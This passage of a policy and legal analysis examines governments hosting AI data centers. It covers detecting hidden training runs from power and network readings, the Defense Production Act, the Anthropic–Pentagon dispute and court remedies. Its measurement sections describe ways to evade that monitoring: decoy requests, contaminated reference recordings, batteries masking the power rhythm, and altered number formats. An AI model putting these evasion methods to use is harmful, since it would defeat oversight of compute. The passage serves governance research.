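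In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier relied heavily on the brief drop in the chip's power use when training updates the model. Training was hardest to detect when it updated only a small add-on to the model and the updates were hidden among decoy requests.

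Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between users' requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) would be the easiest for a landlord to use, because it needs only a meter that reads the whole building's power supply at least twice a second. A government that owned the substation could install one without entering the data halls. The software searches the readings for the rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

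| Measurement | Tested on | Training detected | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% overall accuracy | 43–87%, against evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier |
| Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 recordings of ordinary work, 680 of disguised training | 97% overall accuracy on ordinary work | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
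| Probe, compared with declared work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | None of one disguised run, after training contaminated the reference recording |
| Meter on the building (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data centers | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |

### How the measurements fail

Each method depends on something the developer may control. At a campus on leased land, the developer often owns the chips and runs their software, so it could falsify the chips' readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware to prevent this. A probe avoids the problem, but someone has to install it inside the servers and guard it, which a right to walk through the building would not cover.

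Kimpson's detector also needs an honest recording of the declared work. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 used to set its alarm threshold made it miss one kind of hidden run, and it raised no alarm that anything was wrong.

The building meter is the least proven method, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data center. It detects a rhythm in power use, so bulk document processing could also set it off. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a meter checking every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined a whole day's readings into one test. Batteries that charge and discharge with each training step could hide the rhythm completely. An operator might install them just to protect the grid, so their presence wouldn't prove that the operator was hiding anything. The host would then need a second meter between the batteries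 and the chips, probably inside the tenant's building.

Hiding a training run is expensive without batteries. The most effective disguise in the simulations varied the amount of work in each step, and in a small test it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If that held for frontier models, hiding a 90-day run on a 1-gigawatt campus would cost about $2 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of running costs. Few developers would pay that just for privacy from a landlord, though some might pay it to evade a ban.

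It is harder to measure how much training took place. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a developer declares some work and a verifier checks the site's total energy use against it. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer can choose. The most hidden work the energy reading allows is:

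*((e₁ − e₀) × D + V) / h*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *e₁* and *e₀* are the most and least energy each might use, *V* is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and *h* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose a developer declares 100 operations that might each use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. If it runs them all at 0.8, it has 20 units left for hidden operations. If each of those uses 0.5 units, the developer can fit in 40, provided the chips have time to spare.

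Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips found that, in the worst case, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, because hidden work can use a faster format. Rerunning the declared work and adding other strict checks cut the worst case to about 6% of that capacity. So a host with only a meter might detect a training run but could not reliably enforce a limit on its size.

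Network data has similar limits. On the Japanese cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), the switches' counters combined the traffic from all the jobs in a group of machines, so the researchers could not tell which job had caused it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose a more intrusive method, in which tamper-evident taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip. A developer would resist that because the samples could contain its trade secrets.

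A host can't tell from these power and traffic readings what a model can do. Two runs of the same size could show the same pattern in the readings and still produce models with very different abilities. To find out, the host would have to separately require tests on the model itself.

### Consent, warrants and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that inspectors normally need a warrant to enter the nonpublic areas of a business without consent. They can get one without suspecting a crime if they follow a reasonable inspection plan. The Court exempts closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four, including mining and gun dealing, and refused to add hotels. Data centers would probably not qualify for the exemption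 today.

A tenant can consent to inspection in advance through the lease. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor had given up his claim to privacy in his accounts by agreeing to let the government inspect them. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but government lawyers could still make the same argument. Consent covers only what the tenant agreed to, so a clause about inspecting "the premises" would not obviously let an official copy a disk. The site operator usually can't consent to a search of rooms that only the AI developer controls.

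The law on meters is less settled. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. A business can expect less privacy than a household, but a meter that takes several readings a second reveals more than Naperville's did.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public. These laws mainly concern disclosure and do not clearly stop an official from using inspection findings in the next negotiation with the same tenant. A careful tenant would therefore ask for a clause that also limits how the findings can be used.

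### Inside and outside the fence

The Air Force says in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* that it will try to "move the fence" so that workers can reach a tenant's data center without passing through the base. Where that isn't feasible, workers will have to meet the base's security requirements.

Suppose the Air Force leases land for two identical campuses, one inside the base fence and one outside it. At the campus outside, the Air Force is much like any other landlord. Engineers and chip deliveries come and go without its knowledge, and officials who want to look inside need a right under the lease, the tenant's consent at the time, or a warrant.

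At the campus inside the Air Force base, guards can record every worker's name, employer and arrival time, and see every truck. The Air Force could learn from this when new chips arrive and when extra technicians come to install them, without entering the building.

A government landlord could also keep people out. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), a cook at a privately run cafeteria in a Navy weapons factory lost her entry badge because the security officer decided she did not meet the security requirements. The Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not owe her a hearing. The cafeteria's contract already barred it from employing anyone there who failed those requirements, and a data center lease could include a similar term.

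Most of a developer's engineers can work from elsewhere, but someone has to be on site to replace broken parts. Hardware faults caused most of the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 run. If the guards turned technicians away, a run would slow down as spare machines ran out. A base could create this pressure by processing badges slowly, without giving the notice or time to fix a breach that an eviction requires. A tenant on a base would therefore want the lease to set a deadline for badge decisions and guarantee entry for urgent repairs.

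Some developers may still prefer to be inside a base. CoStar lists established security perimeters among the features that data center companies typically look for, and a military fence would help keep out thieves and saboteurs. But Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security warned in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* that letting many outsiders onto a base creates opportunities for espionage and sabotage. She was particularly concerned about access to training exercises and test facilities. Most of the land in the Air Force's five-base offer was at Edwards, where it tests aircraft.

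### Knowing when a threat would hurt

Information gives a host leverage because the cost of losing a site changes from month to month. In the earlier eviction example, a lost month was assumed to cost a developer twice as much if it delays the next frontier model. An official who has watched the pattern of training runs for six weeks can make a demand in the middle of a run, when losing the site is more likely to cause that delay. Gate records would also help the official judge whether a developer that threatens to leave has started removing its chips.

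A meter covers only the host's own site, but how much computing the developer has elsewhere matters more. The host would have to estimate that from company filings, satellite images or the developer's own statements, and a developer under threat has a strong incentive to exaggerate its alternatives.

A developer that knows its landlord is watching can also move its most important training elsewhere and use the hosted campus to serve users. It can usually redirect users' requests to another data center much faster than it can move a large training run, so the host would be watching work whose interruption would do the developer less harm.

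## The Defense Production Act and what hosting adds to it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for the national defense. The Act covers companies wherever they operate, so a developer that moves its most important training from federal to private land no longer has the government as its landlord but is still subject to the Act. Hosting therefore gives the government more leverage only if owning the site makes an order under the Act easier to enforce or unnecessary.

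### What the Act lets the president do

Title I contains the Act's strongest powers. A federal agency can put a priority rating on a contract, which makes it a rated order. The supplier must fill a rated order before any unrated work, at its normal price, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Agencies use this power regularly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares it to jumping a queue. Applied to an AI model, it would give the government the same product as everyone else, but sooner.

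The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a company reserve capacity, limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use, or stop one activity and divert its facilities to another. In principle, such an order could halt a training run and give the military use of the chips. But the rules reserve allocation for shortages that priority ratings can't solve. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and has rarely done anything similar since, so Rozenshtein regards these broader powers as largely untested.

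Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to make an engineer work. The rules also let a company refuse a rated order for something it produces only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that has used a cluster only to train its own models could refuse on this ground, unless the Commerce Department overruled it. If the developer has rented out some of its computing, it must accept rated orders for at least that much.

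Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected from damages claims by the customers whose work it had to delay.

Title III lets the government spend money instead of giving orders. It can make loans, buy products and install its own equipment in private plants. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration put money into a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. If the government bought generators or chips for a private data center, it would become a partial host without owning the land.

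Title VII lets the government obtain information from companies by subpoenaing records and inspecting their premises. The Biden administration used this title in a 2023 executive order to require AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later rescinded the order.

Title VII also gives competitors some protection from antitrust law if they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense." Trump used those words in a June 2026 memorandum on munitions, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI developers could perhaps use such an agreement to share computing or safety findings in an emergency.

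### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later to September 30, according to an updated version (2026).

The Defense Production Act was probably still in force in early December, but the public evidence is indirect. The *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record, has a division called "authorizing extensions," which might well include another renewal. The administration was also announcing new uses of Defense Production Act funds in late October, but this doesn't prove a renewal, because some spending can continue under older commitments.

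The two earlier extensions moved the expiry date. A House bill would renew the Act for five years and also amend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, although they can arguably place rated orders under already-rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages claims never expire. The power to demand information is written to last two years longer than the rest of the Act. A lapse would therefore weaken the government's ability to claim computing power more than its ability to demand information about how a developer is using it.

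### Laws that allow the government to seize a plant

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes in its history of the law. The government would therefore need another statute to seize a data center.

The Military Selective Service Act still contains a seizure power. The president can order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and, if a company refuses to supply them, take over its plant and run it. The government must pay fair compensation. A separate law on industrial mobilization gives a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent.

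Congress wrote both laws for physical goods such as ammunition and equipment, so the government would have to persuade a court that computing, or a trained model, counts as an article or product. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but that power would fit a campus's fiber links better than its chips. President Truman relied on none of these laws when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court blocked the seizure.

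### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in February 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall during negotiations over a new Pentagon platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

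On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3, carrying out his first threat. There is no public sign that he issued an order under the Act.

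Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. Amodei wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth mainly objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. He argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during combat, that it wanted an approval role in operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two bans.

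The evidence did not support Michael's warning about a shutdown during combat. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot see, change or switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems. The government then relied on a different risk, that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it. That risk is harder to rule out, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

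### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. The government appealed on April 2, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. In her view, Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

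Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and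 bar its use in defense work. Lin's ruling still blocks the broader ban, which would have stopped defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

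Neither lawsuit settles whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act.

### An existing service on new terms, or a new model

The answer depends on what the government demands. The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Rozenshtein distinguished an order to supply Claude without the contractual restrictions from an order to retrain it.

If the government only wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions, it could argue that it was ordering the same product, because the model's weights and abilities would not change. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The rules let a supplier reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, though the Commerce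 Department can override both grounds. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government.

Facts from the California case help both sides. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two bans in the military version of Claude, so deleting them from the contract would have left the software unchanged. That supports the government's view that it wanted the same product. But Anthropic had always included both bans in its terms for the Pentagon, which supports the company's claim that they were regular terms of sale.

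An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that the Act does not clearly require companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply. Some federal agencies have read the Act more broadly. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from unclear wording. The government's best argument from the text is that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology.

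The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies.

Anthropic may also find it harder to argue that retraining Claude for the government is a service it doesn't perform, because it had already built custom Claude models for national security users. A small adjustment might count as an existing service, but removing safety training from the whole model probably would not.

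Rozenshtein expected a company that received such an order to obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which a court can do within days. He also suggested that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior, but Anthropic still refused. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, so their agreement is little evidence of how powerful a threat to use the Act is.

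### The same demand on private and federal land

Suppose the same developer has its own chips at two identical 1-gigawatt campuses, one on private land and one on a military base. For each campus, the Pentagon sends the developer a rated order for 50 megawatts of computing for 90 days and offers to pay for it. Each order covers about $105 million of computing at Epoch AI's estimated cost.

On private land, the developer normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order. The developer rejects it because it has used these chips only for its own training. The Pentagon can ask the Commerce Department to overrule the refusal and then seek an injunction, or prosecutors can bring charges. The developer's executives would worry about prison, but the Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would be trivial for the company, even if general sentencing law raised it considerably.

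A developer on the base faces the same order and has the same grounds for refusing it, but the government can also threaten its lease. In the earlier eviction example, an uncompensated tenant would lose between $18.2 billion and $39.2 billion, depending on how much of its computing was at the site. A real estate office could start the eviction with a notice of breach, without first finding that the computing was necessary for national defense.

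The government would need a breach to do this. Leases commonly require tenants to obey the law, so officials could argue that unlawfully refusing a rated order also violates the lease. This is an inference, since no published lease or solicitation for these AI sites is known to mention rated orders or to make refusing one a default. Most of the lease clauses are unpublished.

The order would go to the developer, while the lease would bind the site operator. If the lease counted subtenants as part of the tenant, as the Army's hay lease does, the developer's refusal could put the operator in breach. The operator and its lender could lose billions of dollars in a dispute over $105 million of computing, so they would probably urge the developer to comply.

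The developer would still have a good defense. If the rules allowed it to reject the order, it broke no law and the operator did not breach the lease. A careful tenant would ask for a clause saying that a dispute over a rated order is not a default until a court rules on it.

Owning the site also gives the government physical access. On private land, officials can demand records and inspections under Title VII, but they generally have to go to court if the company refuses. On the base, gate records and meters could help them check that the 50 megawatts of chips are doing the military's work. Access helps much less when the government wants a different model, because it would still need the developer's engineers.

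| Demand | On private land | What hosting could add |
|---|---|---|
| Computing ahead of other customers | Strong if the developer already sells computing, weaker if it only trains its own models | A threat to the lease, and ways to check compliance |
| An existing model without use restrictions | Disputed, perhaps slightly favoring the government | A threat to the lease |
| A retrained model | Weak, except perhaps for small changes | A threat to the lease, but no access to the engineers |
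| Information about training | Subpoenas and inspections under Title VII | Gate records, meters and any reporting duties in the lease |
| A halt to a training run | An allocation order, largely untested | Control of the power through the operator, if the lease allows a step-in |

Anthropic's refusal suggests that even a large threat can fail when a developer considers the terms fundamental. In the California case, Anthropic submitted evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is less than the loss from eviction in the example, so a developer that depended heavily on a federal site might have decided differently. Such a developer might also have had more time, since the Navy's hospital lease normally allows 60 days to cure a breach, whereas Hegseth gave Anthropic three days.

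### When a host doesn't need the Act

A host that takes computing as rent, as the Army plans to do at Fort Bliss and Dugway, may have no reason to issue a rated order under the Act. The operator could not refuse to provide the computing by arguing that it had never sold such a service, and the Army would keep its claim even if Congress let the Act lapse. The Army would need the Act only to take more than its agreed share or to obtain something the operator doesn't control, such as an AI developer's model.

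A lease might bring in the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic rejected. Hegseth's January order covers contracts through which the Pentagon buys AI services. An ordinary ground lease would not seem to qualify, but the Pentagon could argue that a lease with rent paid in AI services does. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would supply the computing, so the clause in Carlyle's lease would not by itself give the Army rights over the models that Carlyle's subtenants train there.

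The government can also use the Act to help a tenant. A new campus needs transformers and turbines, and manufacturers often have long waiting lists. A priority rating could move the operator's orders ahead of other customers', and the Army could probably justify a rating more easily for a power plant that also backs up a base. This would give a host some leverage before construction, when eviction would do the tenant little harm, because the tenant would gain a great deal from opening a year earlier.

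## What courts would forbid and what they would only make the government pay for

A company that thinks its host government has broken the law can ask a court to order the government to stop or to pay damages. An AI developer halfway through a 90-day training run would much prefer an order to stop, because it could save the run. Damages usually come years later and may not cover the cost of the delay. American courts forbid some kinds of government pressure, allow many others as long as the government pays, and allow a few without payment.

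### Acts a court might forbid

In April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld an order ending the seizure, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that power.

The steel companies won quickly by the standards of a lawsuit, but the same delay would be long for a training run. A trial judge ordered the government out after 22 days, an appeals court suspended the order the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled on day 55. The government had argued that the companies should wait and claim compensation afterwards. The Court replied that owners might recover nothing for an unlawful seizure, and that their losses would be very hard to measure. Later decisions have allowed compensation when officials acted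 within their general duties but misread the law, so owners are now less likely to go uncompensated.

A host government can usually cite a statute for its actions, which Truman could not do when he seized the steel mills. Congress has authorized agencies to lease out land, so an official who uses a power in the lease can cite that authorization. An official who used a power found in neither the lease nor a statute would have no such authorization to cite, just as Truman had none.

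The First Amendment limits even powers that the government clearly has. Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county under a contract that the county could end at will. He often criticized the county commissioners in public, and they ended the contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, even when the government could have ended their contracts for no reason.

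The contractor has to prove that the speech motivated the decision, and the government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. Courts also weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer and defer to its reasonable view of them. The Court noted that the county would have faced a much stricter test if it had used its sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen. A company may therefore have less protection for the same criticism when the government acts as its landlord than when it acts as its regulator.

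*Umbehr* did not involve a lease, but the Supreme Court would probably not give much weight to what the arrangement is called. In a companion case about a towing company, it warned that governments could otherwise escape liability by giving the same job a different label.

Governments often deal with an AI developer only through the site operator, and the First Amendment also limits pressure applied through a third party. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce a third party in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

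Courts distinguish coercion from persuasion by looking at the official's authority, what the official said and how the third party reacted. In NRA v. Vullo, the New York regulator could not excuse herself by pointing out that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. By the same reasoning, a data center operator's real breach of its lease would not excuse an official who used the breach to make the operator drop an outspoken developer.

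The ruling did not win the NRA damages from Vullo. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in New York, the court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). Suing a federal official would be harder still, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't sue federal officers personally for damages over retaliation for speech. A developer would mostly have to rely on a court order telling the government to stop.

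The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious," for example because the agency ignored an important problem or gave a reason that its own evidence contradicts. In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Boston found the Trump administration's 2025 pause in grant funding arbitrary, as the law firm Feldesman reports in *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). But the court also held that the trial judge had no authority to make the government pay the states the money it had withheld.

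### Why contract claims go to a different court

People can sue the federal government only with consent from Congress, which Congress has given in separate laws. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal district courts order an agency to stop doing something. The Tucker Act covers the government's contracts and sends all but small claims to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages, but it can't order the government to keep funding a grant, and it can't protect the funding while the case continues, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains. The court's power to issue orders is mostly limited to disputes over bids for federal contracts.

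The choice of court became much more important in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) describes how agencies ended billions of dollars in grants, usually without accusing the recipients of breaking any terms. In April 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had protected some Education Department grants. It reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let people sue to enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money," and said that suits challenging a grant's termination should be filed in the claims court (PubKGroup, *Supreme Court Says Suits Challenging the Termination of a Grant Should Be...*).

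In August the Court split a case about medical research grants between the claims court and district court. Four justices wanted the whole case in the claims court and four wanted it in district court, so Justice Barrett's vote decided the outcome, as the law firm Blank Rome explains in *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling*. A district court could hear the challenge to the agency's general guidance, but challenges to the termination of particular grants belonged in the claims court.

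A tenant facing eviction could argue that it is suing to keep a building rather than to collect money. But courts also consider the source of the claimed right, and if the tenant's only right to stay comes from the lease, its claim looks like a contract claim. A general policy would be easier to challenge. If the Army announced that it would evict every developer that refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models, a district court could probably review that policy, even if it could not review an individual eviction notice.

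| What the company argues | Where it sues | What it can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| No law allows the seizure | District court | An order to stop |
| The government is punishing speech | District court | An order to stop |
| The agency's decision was arbitrary | District court, unless the claim is really about the lease | An order setting the decision aside |
| The government broke the lease | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
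| The government took property and must pay for it | Court of Federal Claims | Money |

A company can't safely sue in district court and the claims court at once, because 28 U.S.C. 1500 bars the claims court from hearing a claim while a related suit is pending elsewhere. The blog MSLaw concludes that grant recipients will have to withdraw their district court suits before they can ask for damages. A tenant might likewise have to stop fighting its eviction before it could claim compensation.

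If the tenant refused to leave and the government sued for possession in an ordinary court, the tenant could try to argue there that the lease was still in force.

### Paying for a temporary takeover

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay just compensation. Two cases about wartime takeovers in the 1940s show how courts calculate that compensation when the government runs a business and later returns it.

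In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, and it kept them until October. All nine justices agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) that this was a taking. One mining company had lost $36,128.96 during those months, but the Supreme Court upheld an award of only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the government had caused, mainly by raising wages.

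The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942, used it to wash soldiers' clothes and returned it in March 1946. The lower courts awarded the owners $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the plant. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government might also have to pay for the customers the laundry had lost. The owners could have reopened elsewhere if the Army had bought the building outright, but they had to wait because the takeover was temporary.

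*Kimball Laundry* is encouraging for a company whose whole business depends on one site, but the Court set two limits that matter to AI developers. The government pays the market rent, not what the property was worth to its owner. To be compensated for intangibles such as customer loyalty, the owner needs solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for them.

### Broken promises and general laws

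During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators then shut down two of the three institutions that later sued. In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise. The ruling came seven years after the change in the law, and the lower court still had to work out the amount.

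The Court left Congress free to change the rules but read the agreements as promises to cover the buyers' losses if it did. A data center tenant could ask for a similar promise in its lease, but the wording would have to be very clear. Courts presume that a government does not bargain away its power to make laws, and three justices in the *Winstar* majority thought the buyers had to overcome that presumption even to win damages.

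Without such a promise, the sovereign acts doctrine may prevent a tenant from recovering damages. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the Army, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of receiving instructions. The Railroad Administration, another part of the government, then banned silk from freight trains. The price fell while the silk sat in Washington, and the merchant lost $10,811.84. The Supreme Court held that the government owed him nothing, because a "public and general" act does not count as a breach of the government's contracts.

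The doctrine treats the government like a private seller, who would also have been excused if a new law had stopped the trains. It therefore fits badly when the government changes the law to escape its own contracts. Three justices in *Winstar* would deny the defense whenever a substantial part of a law's effect is to release the government from its obligations, even if Congress wrote the law in general terms. Three others would deny it when the government tries to cancel the essential bargain of a contract.

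### What a revocable tenant has left to lose

A tenant that agreed to revocation at will may have little property for the government to take, because a government that revokes the lease is only doing what the lease allows. If the government seizes the site instead, it owes the tenant for the rest of the term, which the Supreme Court measured in *United States v. Petty Motor* (1946) by the notice needed to end the tenancy.

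A 90-day notice period would therefore leave very little to compensate. If the fixed works on a 1-gigawatt campus cost $14 billion and would last 15 years, 90 days of their use would be worth about $230 million, assuming they lose value evenly. The tenant could argue that a buyer would have paid more because nobody expected the government to revoke the lease. That argument is harder to make after *United States v. Fuller* (1973), in which the Supreme Court refused to compensate ranchers for value that their land had gained from revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land.

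Under the Navy's hospital lease, the government can no longer revoke the lease at will once the tenant's financing is approved. That would protect the tenant as well as its lenders, because the tenant could then claim compensation for decades of remaining use instead of 90 days, unless the government kept some other right to end the lease.

### Eviction after public criticism

Suppose the head of an AI developer publicly attacks the Army's surveillance plans. Three weeks later, the Army tells the site operator that it will revoke the lease in 90 days unless the developer leaves.

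The developer has no contract with the Army, but it could still sue, as the NRA sued Vullo without one. Its case would be strong because the Army has obvious power over the operator and made an explicit threat, and the timing suggests that the criticism prompted it. Under *Umbehr*, the Army's right to revoke the lease at will would not by itself defeat the claim.

A district court could probably act in time. In Anthropic's California case, the judge temporarily blocked the government's measures less than four weeks after the company sued. A similar order would let the developer stay in the data center while the case continued.

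The Army would have a stronger case with another reason for ending the lease, such as the unauthorized subtenant in the earlier example. The developer would then look for other tenants that had broken the same rule and kept their leases, or for internal messages about the speech. A national security reason would be harder to overcome. The appeals court in Washington, for example, accepted the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic.

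Even a developer that won its case might not get another lease, because an agency could quietly choose someone else for its next site. *Umbehr* protects contracts that would have renewed automatically, but the Court left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection.

### A one-month takeover in a declared emergency

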